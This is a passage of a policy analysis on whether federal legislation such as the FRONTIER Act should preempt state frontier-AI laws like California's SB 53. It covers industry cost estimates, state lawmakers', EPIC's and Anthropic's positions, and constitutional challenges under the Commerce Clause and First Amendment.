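Technology companies want to follow one set of rules in all 50 states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent laws hurt small businesses most and could make some services leave a state. He cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect for that purpose, according to Keith.

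The frontier laws do not create a conflict like that one. The three states copied much of their text from one another, and the laws' heavier duties apply to about five very large companies. A small business that builds on one of these companies' models has no duties under these laws.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

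A rough calculation shows how strong those assumptions must be. Federal taxes take in about 17% of the economy's output. At that rate, $561 billion in extra revenue requires:

$561 billion / 0.17 = $3.3 trillion in extra output

Over ten years, that is $330 billion a year, so state AI laws would have to reduce US economic output by roughly 1% on average. This is conceivable if states passed many strict laws on how businesses use AI. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

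The estimate is also a poor argument for section 9(b), which would leave most of those laws in place. At the $5 million per company per year assumed earlier, five companies would spend $225 million complying with the frontier laws from 2027 through 2035. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, removing it would not noticeably speed up AI adoption across the economy.

A better argument for a national standard is that federal agencies have far more experience than states in writing technical rules, as Bullock points out. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety work only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what such documents contain. This supports passing a strong federal law, but that law could provide for such standards without stopping states from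 going further.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it would replace what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state" patchwork with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A federal floor, which states could exceed, would weaken that argument. If New York required reports within 24 hours and Illinois required monthly audits, companies would have to follow both. A developer would probably apply the strictest version of each rule everywhere, which is simpler than it sounds but lets one state set the standard for the country.

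### State lawmakers and EPIC

On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the three-year freeze. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The lawmakers predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court against other state measures. Bullock's reading of the draft suggests their fear was reasonable.

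Fiefia, one of the signers, calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches for Congress to learn from. The sponsors did learn from them, taking much of the federal transparency section from SB 53. But Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9(b) divides the work almost the same way. His strongest objection is therefore that states would have to stop before anyone knew whether the federal system worked.

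Bullock worries less about losing today's state laws than about losing the ones states would pass in the next few years, as models become more capable. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If section 9(b) passed and the federal rules turned out to be too weak, only Congress could fix them. An end date for the ban would help, because Congress would have to look at the results before renewing it.

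Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could use ordinary implied preemption to settle any direct conflicts. But courts settle those conflicts one lawsuit at a time, so a company might spend years trying to obey two incompatible rules, or break one and hope to win in court.

### Anthropic's position

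Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium but accepts preemption in exchange for a federal law. In a New York Times essay that June, Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing so fast. He proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace state laws. The company endorsed SB 53 that September but argued that a federal law would be better.

This is close to the trade that Bullock favors, in which a federal rule on audits, transparency or incidents replaces only state rules on the same subject. States would give up little if the federal rule were at least as strong. But Anthropic would also benefit. It already publishes a safety framework and tests its models, so a national standard based on current practice would require little change, and preemption would protect it from stricter state laws later. A federal floor would remove that protection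 because states could still pass stricter laws.

### Challenges that need no federal statute

If Congress passes nothing, companies or the Justice Department could still argue that the state laws violate the Constitution.

One argument against state AI laws relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and limits how far a state can burden it. New York and Illinois regulate models that companies build in California, and a developer can't easily make a separate model for each state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of the pigs in other states. California had lost an earlier case about pigs because Congress had written a preemption clause for slaughterhouses, but no such clause applied in *Ross*. Courts are much more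 likely to strike down a state law if it favors local companies, and California's SB 53 mostly burdens companies in California.

The First Amendment is a bigger threat because it limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about whether its products might cause a catastrophe. California could reply that a framework describes the company's own safety practices, much as a drug label describes side effects, and that courts usually let states require factual, uncontroversial information about a product.

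The requirement to submit risk summaries is probably more vulnerable in court than the requirements to report plain facts, such as a release date or the theft of model weights, because a judgment about catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. Letting companies send the summaries to the state in confidence might not protect the requirement, because the same appeals court also blocked a California rule that required online services to write reports for the state on how their products might harm children.

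The administration could also claim that state AI laws interfere with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with other countries. The United States has no comparable agreement on frontier AI. The September accord is between the White House and American companies, and a state law that makes companies keep similar promises hardly undermines it.

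Companies could also object to vague wording. A developer fined for not reporting a "materially increased catastrophic risk" might argue that nobody could have known which risks met that standard. New York can reduce this problem by writing regulations that give examples, but California's emergency office has less power to do so.

A federal statute would settle the Commerce Clause question, since Congress can regulate interstate trade directly, but it would leave the First Amendment question open, because that amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If a court ruled that California can't make a company publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, the same reasoning would threaten the FRONTIER Act's transparency reports.
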